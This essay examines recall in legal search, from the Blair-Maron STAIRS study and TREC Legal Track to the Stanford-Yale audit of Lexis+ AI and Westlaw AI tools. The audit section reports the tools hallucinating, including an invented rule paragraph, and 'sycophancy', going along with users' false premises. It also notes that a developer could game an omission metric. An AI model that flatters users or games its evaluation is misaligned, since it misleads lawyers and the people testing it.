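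The BART collection was harder to sample than this. According to Blair, most requests had only 100 to 200 relevant documents, or at most half a percent of the collection. If a request had 150 and the search found 30 of them, a random 1,000 of the remaining documents would contain about three relevant ones. A count of three is consistent with any recall from about 8% to 55%, a range too wide to be of much use. As a check, the researchers drew a random sample from the whole collection and found no missed relevant documents in it. That is weak evidence that the searches missed nothing, since in the example above a sample of 200 would contain no missed relevant documents more than half the time.

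They therefore took their samples from places where missed documents were likely to be. Suppose a lawyer was satisfied with the documents that contained all four of the words "train", "brake", "accident" and "report" (an invented query). Documents that contain the first three words but not "report" are near misses, as are those that lack only one of the other words. There are 14 ways to leave out one, two or three of the four words, and each gives a set of documents that does not overlap with the other sets or with the original results. The researchers also widened the sets with synonyms. They drew random samples from the sets, estimated how many relevant documents each contained, and added up the estimates.

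The lawyers judged these samples without knowing that they were not ordinary search results. To test the lawyers' consistency, the researchers also sent them some sets of documents a second time, and no document moved from relevant to irrelevant or back. (Whether two different lawyers would have agreed with each other is another matter, which later tests of legal search took up.)

This method leaves out any relevant document outside the sampled sets, so the published recall figures are maximums, apart from sampling error. Blair and Maron thought they might have found fewer than half of the relevant documents that the searches missed, in which case a measured recall of 20% would correspond to a true recall of 11% or less. The 1986 paper gives the 20.0% average a margin of plus or minus 4.9 points, which the variation among the forty requests would produce by itself. This margin does not account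 for relevant documents that the sampling could not reach.

### Why the searches failed

STAIRS searched documents for the words it was given. To find every document about a subject, a searcher had to guess the many different words that writers had used to discuss it.

To find documents about the accident, the paralegals searched for "accident" along with relevant names. Blair and Maron found others that called it an "event", an "incident", a "problem" or a "difficulty", often without any of the names. Word choice depended partly on the writer. Critics of the people involved wrote "accident", while those who might have been at fault preferred phrases like "unfortunate situation". One set of minutes opened with a speaker saying that everyone knew why they were there. Other relevant documents discussed only the technical causes of the accident or were written before it happened.

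Another request concerned "trap correction". The researchers discovered that some documents called it the "wire warp" and others the "shunt correction system". Its inventor called it the "Roman circle method", and in a city where engineers had tested it, it was known as the "air truck". The researchers spent more than 40 hours searching for these different names and stopped because they ran out of time. In another case they added 26 words and phrases to the searchers' original three, and each addition brought in more relevant documents.

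More ordinary obstacles included misspellings, such as "guage" for "gauge" and "correspondance" for "correspondence", and slang, such as "fried" for a burned-out circuit. A search for "steel quantity" missed documents that gave only the number of girders, beams and frames.

A searcher could try to get around all this with broader queries, but some single words brought back more than 10,000 documents. The natural response is to require a second word, and then a third, and every added word excludes some relevant documents along with the irrelevant ones. Blair and Maron illustrate this with made-up probabilities. Suppose that the searcher has a 60% chance of thinking of one useful word and a 50% chance of thinking of another, and that 70% of relevant documents contain the first word and 60% contain the second. If all of these are independent, the chance that a query requiring both words retrieves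 a given relevant document is

0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 12.6%.

With five words and 70% for every probability, the result is 0.7¹⁰, or under 3%. This calculation shows why narrow queries miss so much, but it exaggerates the problem for a whole search, because the paralegals pooled the results of many queries. Documents about the same subject also tend to share vocabulary, so the words are not independent.

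The company had already tried to solve the problem of synonyms by having an engineer build a thesaurus for STAIRS, which took 18 months and cost about $150,000. Blair reports that during the test the thesaurus turned up no relevant documents that plain searching had missed. It linked related engineering terms, but the lawyers needed one that covered the different ways people had talked about the legal issues.

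### Why the lawyers did not notice

The results astonished the lawyers. They had worked on the suit from the beginning and had seen the documents before, so it seems odd that they missed four-fifths of the relevant ones without suspecting it.

The main reason is that they saw only what the searches had found, and most of that was relevant. Blair connects this with what the information scientist Don Swanson called the "fallacy of abundance" in 1960. In a large collection, people can easily find something useful on almost any subject, and finding plenty makes them think they have missed little. Someone who finds 30 relevant documents can't tell from them whether the collection holds 40 or 150.

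Blair concluded that a simpler explanation, that the lawyers confused precision with recall, did not fully explain their misjudgment. Lawyers who made this mistake would take a high share of relevant documents in the stack as a sign that the stack was complete. When the researchers tested this, precision was 85.4% for the requests where the lawyer accepted the first set of documents and 79.0% overall, a difference that was not statistically significant. In several cases the lawyers asked for more searching even though precision was already above 75%, and in others they ended up satisfied after precision had dropped sharply.

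The lawyers' memory of the documents was of limited help. They sometimes said they remembered more relevant documents than the search had found, and kept searching, but by the time they finished they always believed they had at least 75% of the relevant documents. They remembered the gist of what they had read, which was enough to recognize a document but not to know the exact words to search for or how many such documents there were.

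This evidence of overconfidence is limited because it comes from the written statements of satisfaction of only two lawyers, who did not estimate recall separately for each request. A tired lawyer might have signed off despite private doubts. But even a lawyer who believed that a typical search had found only half of the documents would have overestimated recall by a factor of two and a half. The searchers were not unusually weak, either. IBM brought potential customers to watch them work and considered them better at demonstrating STAIRS than its own representatives. IBM had also said that its internal studies showed recall of 80% to 90%.

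### The argument with Salton

Beyond reporting their measurements, Blair and Maron argued that full-text search was unlikely to work well on any large collection, and that earlier tests had looked good only because their collections were small. They also argued that storing the full text would cost more than having people index the documents by subject.

Salton (1986), in *Another Look at Automatic Text-Retrieval Systems*, disputed this. Salton, a computer scientist at Cornell who had run some of the earlier tests, accepted the STAIRS figures and agreed that lawyers often need high recall. But he considered the result typical of working systems and even rather good, because recall and precision usually trade off against each other. He compared it with two older evaluations, one of Medlars, a medical search service whose documents human experts had indexed by subject, and one of several ways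 of searching a NASA collection.

| System | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| STAIRS | 20% | 75% |
| Medlars, narrow searches | 19% | 80% |
| Medlars, average | 58% | 50% |
| Medlars, broad searches | 89% | 20% |
| NASA, words in titles and abstracts | 78% | 63% |
| NASA, subject terms assigned by people | 56% | 74% |

(The 75% for STAIRS is roughly the average weighted by the size of each search.) On these numbers, STAIRS performed about as well as a narrow search of a professionally indexed collection. Broad searches of Medlars reached 89% recall by returning 500 to 600 documents out of more than 700,000, a large but manageable number to read. The NASA collection had 44,000 documents, slightly more than the BART collection, and searching the words of its abstracts gave better recall than searching its subject terms. Salton therefore thought the kind of query and the similarity of the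 documents mattered more than the size of the collection. He also pointed out that Blair and Maron had not compared STAIRS with a manual index or with a smaller collection, so their data could not show that either would have done better.

That last objection is correct. Blair and Maron published a point-by-point reply in *Information Processing and Management* in 1990, after it had circulated among researchers for some years. But in 1996 Blair acknowledged that they had never compared STAIRS with manual indexing, and said only that manual indexing would probably not have done much worse than 20%. He also explained that their harsh verdict had a lot to do with cost. In the late 1970s someone had to type each document into STAIRS and check it, at $26 apiece, or more than $1 million for the collection. By 1996 most documents started out on a computer, and Blair granted that the "better than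 nothing" case for full-text search had become more convincing. He still thought it inadequate by itself where missing something would have serious consequences.

Salton's comparison also has a weakness, because it depends on recall figures from other studies. Blair had already cited Swanson's argument that the Medlars evaluation estimated recall by biased methods. If evaluators don't search thoroughly for the documents a system missed, they find few of them and overestimate recall. The Medlars figures of 58% and 89% may therefore be too high, and the gap between them and STAIRS may come partly from how thoroughly each team searched. This does not support Blair and Maron's preference for manual indexing, though, because if the recall of other systems was lower than their evaluators believed, then 20% was closer to normal, as Salton had said.

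The experiment's measurement of 20% recall holds, within the sampling limits already described, and the lawyers believed they had found 75% of the relevant documents. Salton's article disputes neither point, and the lawyers were mistaken whether 20% was good or bad by the standards of the time. But the experiment does not show that full-text search is worse than the alternatives, and one collection cannot establish how recall changes with size. The 20% figure also does not transfer to other collections, because the BART documents all concerned one project, so relevant and irrelevant ones shared much of their vocabulary, and some of the people who wrote them had reasons to be vague.

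### From missed evidence to missing cases

A lawyer reading an AI answer is in a similar position. In the commuting example, where recall was also 20% (eight decisions out of forty), the lawyer could open all eight links, confirm that every case exists and says what the answer claims, and still not know that the controlling case was missing. These checks test only precision. The lawyer may be even less likely to suspect a gap than the BART lawyers were, because a finished answer reads as if the research were complete. STAIRS produced no written answers, so the experiment didn't test this, but later trials with users give more direct evidence.

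There are good reasons not to apply this figure to legal research. Blair and Maron studied a search for evidence within one lawsuit, where lawyers want everything that bears on an issue. Oard, Baron and colleagues (2010) explain in *Evaluation of Information Retrieval for E-Discovery* that research into the law is different. A lawyer stating a legal position rarely needs more than a handful of cases, and publishers can afford to index court decisions in detail. Missing thirty-two cases may do no harm if they all repeat the rule in the eight that were found, but it does harm if one of them binds the court and sets a different rule. The closest figure in the STAIRS study is therefore probably the 48% recall for vital documents, though it comes from a very different collection.

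Search technology has also changed. An embedding search, which compares meanings as well as words, should have much less trouble connecting "accident" with "unfortunate situation", although it might not connect "trap correction" with "air truck". Court opinions use more standard language than engineers' memos, but Blair notes that a test by the law librarian Daniel Dabney found similarly poor recall in case law databases, and that Westlaw's internal studies found the same. Unlike the BART memos, court decisions cite each other. A lawyer who doubts that an answer is complete can look up later decisions that cite a good case from it, and perhaps find the missing one without having to guess its words.

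## Relevance judgments and recall in later tests of legal search

In the BART experiment, the lawyer who wrote a request also decided which documents were relevant to it. That is reasonable if the aim is to satisfy that lawyer, but a colleague might have graded the same documents differently, which would have changed the recall figure. Researchers had to deal with this problem after 2006, when they began testing legal search on millions of documents with hundreds of people doing the grading.

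### The TREC Legal Track

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) is a yearly exercise in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives research teams the same documents and search requests and compares their results. From 2006 to 2011, TREC included a Legal Track on finding evidence for lawsuits. Baron, a lawyer at the US National Archives who helped start the track, traces the idea to a search of White House email for the government's case against the tobacco companies. Oard and colleagues recount that the queries matched 200,000 of 18 million messages, and that 25 people spent six months reading them.

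TREC usually identified relevant documents by pooling. The organizers combined the top 100 or so results from each system, had people judge that pool, and treated everything outside it as irrelevant. This works only if the systems together find nearly all the relevant documents. The Legal Track's first collection held 6.9 million records from tobacco lawsuits. In 2006 the organizers wrote narrow requests, hoping that each would have a few hundred relevant documents. In 2007 they again used narrow requests but sampled more deeply, and they estimated an average of about 17,000 relevant documents per request.

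Later tests used stratified sampling, which divides a collection into groups and draws a separate random sample from each. In one version, documents that every team returned form one group, documents that no team returned form another, and documents that only some teams returned make up the rest. If the group that no team returned contains 6.6 million documents, and five in a random sample of 1,000 are judged relevant, then every team missed an estimated 33,000 relevant documents (0.005 × 6.6 million). Unlike Blair and Maron's samples, this one can include documents that resemble nothing anyone searched for. But each of the five judgments represents 6,600 documents, so one mistake among them would change the estimate by that many.

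A low rate of grading errors can therefore badly distort the result. Suppose a request has 1,000 relevant documents among seven million, and a system finds 800 of them, so its true recall is 80%. If the graders wrongly accept one irrelevant document in 500, they add about 14,000 documents to the count of relevant ones, and measured recall falls to roughly 5%. Oard and colleagues concluded that their methods could not reliably measure recall for requests with very few relevant documents. The same problem affects tests for any rare fault. If a research tool invents a case in one answer in a thousand, and graders wrongly flag one sound answer in a hundred, the measured rate will be about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate.

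The track's Ad Hoc task compared automatic searches with queries that two lawyers had negotiated, as opposing sides might in a real suit. For a request about studies of indoor air quality and health, the lawyers agreed on documents with "air quality" within fifteen words of "health", plus a word such as "research" or "study". In 2007 the lawyers' queries found at most 22% of the relevant documents, with a precision of 29%. Recall was similar in the STAIRS experiment, which used a very different collection. No team's ranked search did better on average in 2007 when returning the same number of documents. In 2008, when the requests were broader, seven of the ten teams had a search with higher recall than the lawyers' queries.

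The Interactive task gave each request a Topic Authority, a senior lawyer who had the final say on what counted as relevant. Teams could question this lawyer for up to ten hours. Volunteers then judged a sample of documents, the teams appealed judgments they thought wrong, and the Topic Authority ruled on the appeals. In 2008 the teams appealed 966 of about 13,500 judgments and won 762 of those appeals. Teams had good reason to appeal the judgments they expected to overturn, so the 79% success rate does not mean that most judgments were wrong.

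All four teams in 2008 searched for documents about cigarette marketing in shops. One team found 62% of the relevant documents, while the others each found less than 20%. All four had precision above 70%. The team that found the most had spent about eight hours with the Topic Authority, far more than the others. Those conversations plausibly made the difference, though Oard and colleagues acknowledge that four teams are too few to prove it. A research assistant that answers a one-sentence question has much less information about what the lawyer wants.

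The 2009 task used email from the bankrupt energy company Enron. Of 24 submissions, five reached 70% recall, and four of those also reached 70% precision. According to NIST's *Overview* of the 2011 track, teams in that final year ranked 685,592 documents for three requests and could ask a Topic Authority for up to 1,000 rulings on each request. The graders, as well as the software, limit how high measured recall can go. The official report, quoted on the software vendor CloudNine's blog, concluded that several teams' recall was about as high as current methods could reasonably measure.

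### When the experts disagree

Harter (1996), in *Variations in relevance assessments and the measurement of retrieval effectiveness*, complained that researchers knew judges of relevance disagreed but had hardly studied how this affected their results. Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, studied this using three sets of judgments on 49 TREC requests. The overlap between two judges is the number of documents both call relevant divided by the number that at least one does. The three pairs of judges had overlaps of 42% to 49%, though all were professionals. Voorhees inferred a practical ceiling for search systems of about 65% precision at 65% recall, because the judges agreed no better than that.

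However, the ranking of the systems hardly changed when Voorhees switched from one judge's decisions to another's. A strict judge lowers every system's score, so the better ones tend to stay ahead. Other researchers have since replicated the result, according to *Variations in Assessor Agreement in Due Diligence* (2025). If it carries over to AI research tools, a finding that one tool beats another by a wide margin is more reliable than a finding that a tool has 80% recall. But this depends largely on the judges being neutral, and a vendor that writes the answer key could easily favor its own reading of a question.

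Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot (2010), in *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery*, studied disagreement among professional document reviewers. When the telephone company Verizon bought MCI, the Justice Department demanded documents, and 225 lawyers read 1.6 million items at a cost of $13.6 million. About two years later, two teams of five experienced reviewers independently reread a random sample of 5,000 items.

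| | Team B: relevant | Team B: not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A: relevant | 580 | 629 | 1,209 |
| Team A: not relevant | 858 | 2,933 | 3,791 |
| Total | 1,438 | 3,562 | 5,000 |

The teams agreed on 3,513 documents, or 70.3%. That sounds respectable, but most of the agreement was about irrelevant documents, and two people who mostly say "no" will often agree by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance,

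κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Team A called 24.2% of the documents relevant and Team B 28.8%. By chance, both would say "relevant" for 0.242 × 0.288 = 7.0% of documents and "not relevant" for 0.758 × 0.712 = 54.0%, so the agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is 61.0%. Kappa is then (0.703 − 0.610) / (1 − 0.610), or about 0.24. The graders in the Stanford audit of legal research tools reached 0.77.

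The percentages can be quite misleading without this correction for chance agreement. Team A agreed with the original lawyers on 75.6% of the documents, more often than it agreed with Team B, but the kappa for Team A and the original lawyers was only 0.16. The original lawyers had marked just 9.8% of the sample relevant, so a reviewer who marked every document irrelevant would have agreed with them 90.2% of the time, with a kappa of zero.

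Oot, a senior Verizon lawyer and one of the researchers, then ruled on the 1,487 documents the two teams had disagreed about. In *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, Grossman and Cormack (2011) used these rulings as a second answer key and calculated the two teams' scores against it.

| Answer key | Team A recall | Team A precision | Team B recall | Team B precision |
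|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original lawyers' decisions | 48.8% | 19.7% | 53.9% | 18.3% |
| Senior lawyer's rulings | 77.1% | 60.9% | 83.6% | 55.5% |

Both rows use the same decisions by the two teams, and only the answer key differs. The second key favors the teams because it counts their shared decisions as correct, but the gap still shows that a recall figure means little unless readers know who decided what was relevant. In another experiment, Barnett and Godjevac (2011) had seven groups review the same material. All seven agreed on 43% of the document families (an email and its attachments, for example), and they unanimously called only 9% relevant.

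Some of this variation in relevance judgments comes from carelessness or fatigue, and some is strategic. The senior lawyers at TREC said they set the threshold for relevance differently depending on the opponent and the risk of handing a document over. Roitblat and colleagues argue that such choices are at least consistent enough for software to copy.

### Can software beat human reviewers?

Roitblat and colleagues also had two commercial systems sort the Verizon documents. Measured against the original decisions, the systems had recall of 46% and 53%, about the same as the human teams, and precision of 27% and 29%, which was better than the teams'. But Oard and colleagues thought it hard to draw clear conclusions from the comparison because the human teams agreed so poorly with the original decisions.

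Grossman and Cormack used data from TREC 2009 to compare technology-assisted review with manual review more directly. In technology-assisted review, people judge a small part of a collection and software uses their decisions to sort the rest. One team, from the legal search company H5, wrote large numbers of narrow queries and refined them by sampling. The other, at the University of Waterloo, adapted a program for filtering spam. The teams' reviewers looked at 0.5% to 4.1% of the 836,165 documents, depending on the request. Across five requests, the two teams averaged 76.7% recall and 84.7% precision. TREC's own first-round reviewers, who were law students and professional document reviewers, averaged 59.3% recall and 31.7% precision.

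The difference in average recall was not statistically significant, and the human reviewers had somewhat higher recall on two of the five requests. Grossman and Cormack chose the two of eleven teams whose results were most likely to support their claim, and Cormack had run one of those teams. They corrected their significance tests for this selection. No one had read the whole collection by hand, so the human scores are projections from samples. On one request the law students had a precision of only 5.0%. There were so many irrelevant documents that wrongly accepting about 4% of them would have been enough to produce that figure, by a rough calculation from the published data.

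Grossman and Cormack's title claims only that technology-assisted review *can* be better, and their data support that for precision. They do not show that a typical product is better, and the same caution applies when a legal AI vendor publishes its best results.

Grossman and Cormack also examined why the reviewers had missed relevant documents, using 211 examples from two requests. They attributed 65% to plain error. In response to a request about destroying documents, for instance, a reviewer passed over an email whose writer planned to be "shredding" until 11 a.m. They attributed another 31% to misreading the instructions. For example, the Topic Authority had counted automatic warnings that ask users with full mailboxes to delete messages as relevant to the same request, but a reviewer could easily have thought otherwise. They considered only 4% debatable. But they had selected documents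 that both the software team and the Topic Authority called relevant, which probably excluded many of the debatable ones.

Grossman and Cormack's *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review* returned to whether such inconsistency is mainly error or difference of opinion. A lawyer's commentary, e-Discovery Team's *Analysis of the Official Report on the 2011 TREC Legal Track* (2012), contrasts their answer, human error, with research by Webber, Chandar and Carterette that suggests relevance is inherently fuzzy. The cause matters for test design because a second reading can catch plain errors, but if two careful lawyers honestly differ, the fairest result may be a range.

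### Searching for law instead of evidence

These experiments were about evidence. In legal research, the nearest equivalent to asking several reviewers is running the same search in several databases. In *The Algorithm as a Human Artifact* (2017), the law librarian Mart compared the first ten cases returned by Casetext, Fastcase, Google Scholar, Lexis Advance, Ravel and Westlaw. On average, 40% of the cases appeared in only one database's results, and about 7% appeared in all six. Mart judged 67% of Westlaw's results and 57% of Lexis Advance's relevant, compared with roughly 40% for the others.

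Two databases that return different results may be equally good, since each might return ten good cases that support the same rule. Some of the cases unique to one database were irrelevant, and ten results can't show what a longer search would have found. Still, a retrieval-augmented tool typically writes from the top of such a list. Two tools could accurately describe almost entirely different cases and leave their users with different understandings of the law. The databases have changed considerably since 2017, so the percentages are out of date, but the problem remains whenever a tool passes only a few documents to its model.

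Researchers can measure recall directly with a benchmark if they know the right documents in advance. For *LePaRD* (2024), Mahari, Stammbach and colleagues collected millions of passages in which US federal judges cite earlier decisions. A system receives the text leading up to a citation and must find the passage that the judge used. The best models reached 59% recall when the researchers limited the task to the 10,000 most-cited passages. The judges' citations supply the correct answers at no cost, but a system gets no credit for finding a different passage that would have served just as well, so 59% may understate its usefulness. The figure may also overstate usefulness, because the most-cited passages are probably the easiest to find and a lawyer may need an obscure one.

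*A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (2025), by Zheng, Guha and colleagues, tests searches in which the question and the answer have few words in common. One part pairs bar exam practice questions, which describe events and leave the reader to identify the legal issue, with passages that explain the relevant rule. The other part uses questions about state housing law that require finding the right statutes. Existing search methods performed poorly on both. The failure resembles the plane crash question from the Stanford audit, where the tool searched for "motion to dismiss" when the issue was negligence. Embeddings help with synonyms, but these searches also require some legal analysis to determine what to look for.

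### True, well cited and incomplete

Suppose an assistant answers the commuting question by accurately describing four decisions in which courts sided with the employer, with working links, but omits a Sixth Circuit decision that went the other way. The answer contains no hallucination, because every sentence is true and supported by its citation, but the lawyer misses the one decision that binds the court.

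A hallucination rate is based only on what an answer says, so omitting a relevant decision counts as an error only if it makes something else in the answer untrue. If the omitted decision says that Ohio employers have a certain duty, "Employers in Ohio have no such duty" would be false, but "several courts have found no such duty" would still be true. A cautiously worded answer can therefore leave out a great deal without affecting the score. The Stanford audit's "incomplete" label doesn't cover such omissions either, because it applies to refusals and to answers without citations.

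The best objection to completeness as a goal is that a lawyer rarely needs more than the handful of cases that Oard and colleagues had in mind. If forty decisions repeat a rule, an answer with the three strongest is better than one with all forty. But the introduction to *Legal Information Retrieval* (2023), a collection of workshop papers, describes the search for case law as strongly recall-oriented, like the search for evidence.

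The objection holds for cases that repeat each other, but the handful may leave out cases that matter. No other case among the forty can replace a binding decision, a recent case that narrows the rule, or the best authority for the other side. The opposing lawyer has a strong incentive to find such a case. The American Bar Association's model ethics rules also require lawyers to tell the court about directly adverse authority from the controlling jurisdiction if they know of it and the other side hasn't mentioned it.

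Even a good search can miss one of a few essential sources. If a question depends on three authorities and a tool has an independent 80% chance of finding each, it finds all three only about 51% of the time (0.8³). Users are unlikely to notice the omission. Grossman and Cormack cite a 2009 experiment by Dostert and Kelly in which most participants thought they had found 51% to 60% of the relevant documents, when average recall was 7%.

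### How to measure what an answer leaves out

One method is to have experts list the necessary authorities for each question before they see any tool's answer. Two or three specialists would work separately, and a senior lawyer would then settle their differences, as the Topic Authorities did. The list should group interchangeable cases, so that citing any one is enough. It also needs a date, because a new decision can change it. Overlap would be a more natural measure of the specialists' agreement than kappa, because they would all leave out almost every case in the database.

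Experts forget things, so the testers could also pool the authorities that several tools cite, remove the tools' names and have lawyers judge whether each authority is relevant. Relevant cases that no tool finds would still be left out of the count, which would make every tool's recall look too high. Products that search the same database may well miss the same cases. The pool should therefore include authorities found by skilled human researchers, who could also follow citations from the cases already in it. At TREC in 2006, an expert searching interactively did better than both the automatic systems and the negotiated queries.

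The authorities also need to be graded by importance, because a simple count can give the less useful tool a higher score. Suppose the list for a question holds one controlling decision, one important contrary decision and eight that repeat the general rule. Tool A cites six of those eight and nothing else, while Tool B cites the controlling decision, the contrary one and one of the eight. Tool A has 60% recall and Tool B 30%. If the controlling decision is worth ten points, the contrary one five and each of the others one, Tool A scores 6 out of 23 (26%) and Tool B 16 out of 23 (70%). These weights are arbitrary, so it would be clearer to report separately the share of answers that miss a controlling authority.

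This would be slow. The volunteers at TREC in 2008 judged about 21.5 documents an hour, and court opinions are often longer and harder than business records. Testers would also have to publish precision and the hallucination rate alongside any omission rate. Otherwise a developer could improve the omission rate by having the tool list every case its search returned, leaving the lawyer to work out which ones matter.

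## An independent audit of Lexis and Westlaw tools

*Hallucination-Free?*, an audit by six researchers from Stanford and Yale, tested whether the Lexis and Westlaw tools still misstated the law or cited sources that did not support their claims. It did not try to measure what the tools left out. The paper first circulated as a preprint in May 2024 and appeared in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* in April 2025. The researchers call it the first systematic assessment of leading AI tools on realistic legal research tasks. Both vendors disputed the audit.

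### The questions and the grading

The researchers preregistered their 202 questions on March 22, 2024, by depositing the list with a public registry before running the test. This kept them from trying many questions and publishing only the ones that made the tools fail, though they could still choose questions they expected to be hard. Before registering, they had tried one of the questions, about the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions. After registering, they reworded 15, mostly to clarify that a question about, for example, the Southern District of Indiana meant the federal court there. Leaving out the reworded questions lowers the commercial tools' hallucination rates by one or two percentage points.

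The largest group, with 80 questions, covered general legal research. It included bar exam practice questions, requests for well-known rules (such as the four factors of fair use in copyright law), and questions about how one Supreme Court decision had treated another. Another 70 questions had answers that depended on place or time, including the commuting question and others on which the federal circuits disagree or the law had recently changed. Twenty-two rested on a false premise. One of these asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would have reached a solar panel. The last 30 asked for simple facts about a case, such as its year or the judge who wrote the opinion.

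The researchers put these questions to LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and to two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. Ask Practical Law AI searches only Thomson Reuters's own how-to guides and articles, while the other two search cases and statutes. For comparison, they also tested GPT-4 closed-book and told it to cite case law and not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary". That instruction probably made GPT-4 answer some questions it would otherwise have declined, so its error rate may be a little higher than a typical user would have seen.

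LexisNexis's terms prohibit automated access, so a person had to paste each question into a new conversation. The researchers ran Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI and GPT-4 between March 22 and April 22, 2024, and the Westlaw tool between May 23 and 27.

Three people graded the answers by hand, with one person grading each answer. A fourth then regraded 48 of the answers using only the written grading instructions, without having seen the first grades. The two sets of grades matched on 41 of the 48 answers (85.4%), with a kappa of 0.77. That is good agreement for legal material, but with so small a sample, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 73% to 93%.

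### How the tools scored

The last column of this table shows how often the tool hallucinated when incomplete answers (mostly refusals and answers without citations) are excluded.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among responsive answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 131 (65%) | 37 (18%) | 34 (17%) | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 85 (42%) | 51 (25%) | 66 (33%) | 44% |
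| Ask Practical Law AI | 40 (20%) | 128 (63%) | 34 (17%) | 46% |
| GPT-4, closed-book | 98 (49%) | 17 (8%) | 87 (43%) | 47% |

With 202 questions, these rates have a margin of error of roughly five to seven points, so the gap between Lexis+ AI and the Westlaw tool is too wide to be due to chance.

All three commercial tools hallucinated on fewer questions than GPT-4. For the two Thomson Reuters products, this was largely because they answered fewer questions. Their responsive answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. The Westlaw tool appears to have run on GPT-4, yet it gave 85 accurate answers, while GPT-4 gave 98 without any documents. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that retrieval had solved the problem.

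The number of hallucinated answers in each group gives a better idea of where retrieval helped.

| Questions | Number | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General research | 80 | 16 | 27 | 11 | 34 |
| Place or time | 70 | 13 | 29 | 18 | 34 |
| False premise | 22 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Facts about a case | 30 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 17 |

Retrieval helped most with questions about facts of particular cases. GPT-4 named the wrong judge for nine of ten opinions, while Lexis+ AI named the wrong judge for none. But Lexis+ AI did not fully answer seven of those ten questions, and the Westlaw tool did not fully answer nine, even though the opinions should have been in their databases.

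On the 22 questions with a false premise, GPT-4 hallucinated less often than either Lexis+ AI or the Westlaw tool. Ask Practical Law AI had the lowest count only because it left 20 of them incomplete. Lexis+ AI answered all 20 requests for a well-known rule accurately, while GPT-4 hallucinated on one and the Westlaw tool on nine. These groups are small, but the results suggest that retrieving documents can make an answer worse when the model could state the rule without them, perhaps because they add material it can misinterpret.

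The tools also gave some very good answers. One question, taken from a Supreme Court case, asked whether a six-year time limit applied to certain whistleblower claims. The question's premise was mistaken because Congress had changed the law after that case. Lexis+ AI pointed this out and cited the updated statute.

### Four errors up close

Someone who gets a mortgage by fraud has to repay the lender, minus the value of any part of the lost property that has been returned. In *Robers v. United States*, the Supreme Court held that because the bank lost money, giving it the house returns nothing until the bank sells it. The Westlaw tool cited the case for the opposite rule, that the bank gets back part of the loan money when it takes the house. A lawyer who trusted the answer would have credited the defendant with the value of the house on the day the bank took it, which in a falling market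 could be far more than the sale brought in.

The bankruptcy paragraph that the Westlaw tool invented was supposedly part of Rule 4007, which covers complaints that a particular debt should survive a bankruptcy. It described the rule's deadlines as "jurisdictional", which would mean that a court has no power to hear a case filed late, even if the other side never objects. The rule contains no such paragraph, and its deadlines are probably not jurisdictional, because the Supreme Court held in *Kontrick v. Ryan* (2004) that the deadlines in a closely related rule are not. A debtor's lawyer who believed the tool might see no hurry in objecting to a late complaint, and could lose the objection by waiting.

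An answer from Lexis+ AI wrongly stated that when a driver can't produce identification, police may search the places in the car where a wallet might be hidden. The court had allowed such a search in a California case, *Arturo D.*, but the answer cited *People v. Lopez*, the decision that overturned *Arturo D.* The link would have led to a real case on the right subject, and a citator check would not have flagged *Lopez*, which was still good law. A lawyer would have had to read the opinion to learn that the search was no longer legal.

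In response to one question about the fictional Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, Lexis+ AI retrieved *Luther v. Locke*, an unpublished order from Virginia that hardly any later decision had cited. The researchers think the search picked it because the plaintiff's name was Luther and the short order used the word "judge" nine times. The answer credited the opinion to Judge Wilgarten but then described an appeal from a decision by "Judge Ellis". A third judge, Brinkema, had written the order. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on both questions about Judge Wilgarten, while GPT-4 and the Westlaw tool answered both accurately.

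The article's tables of examples list 20 hallucinations from the commercial tools. None is an invented case, and the bankruptcy paragraph is the closest to one. This fits the vendors' narrower claim that retrieval mostly stops a model from inventing cases, although *Hallucination-Free?* also mentions a law professor's 2024 report that Lexis+ AI had cited cases decided in 2025.

### Bad searches and bad reading

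The tools listed the documents they retrieved, so the researchers could compare each faulty answer with its sources and judge what had probably gone wrong. "Naive retrieval" means the search missed the most relevant sources. "Inapplicable authority" means the tool relied on a document from the wrong court, statute or period, or on an overruled case. "Reasoning error" means the model had suitable text but misread it or drew the wrong conclusion. "Sycophancy" means the tool went along with a user's mistake. An answer could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

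| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Inapplicable authority | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Sycophancy | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Retrieval was the most common problem at Lexis+ AI, and reasoning was the most common at Westlaw. But the two tools had about the same amount of trouble finding the right law, and nearly all of the difference between them came from what the model did with the documents. The percentages make Westlaw's searches look much better than Lexis+ AI's because they are shares of each tool's hallucinated answers, and the Westlaw tool had nearly twice as many. Bad retrieval contributed to about 16 hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI and 13 from Westlaw, inapplicable authority to about 13 and 15, and reasoning errors to about 10 and 40.

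These diagnoses are partly guesswork, because the researchers could not see which passages the software had given the model. If the software had left out the crucial sentence from a relevant case, the resulting mistake would have looked like bad reasoning.

The Westlaw tool left some statements uncited, which could have been a deliberate design choice. The researchers asked it about the "equity clean-up" doctrine, which lets a court hearing one kind of claim also decide related claims. The tool stated the rule correctly, then added an exception without a citation. The exception's wording appeared in a 2003 Missouri decision listed in the search results below the answer, but the Missouri Supreme Court had overruled that decision on the same point.

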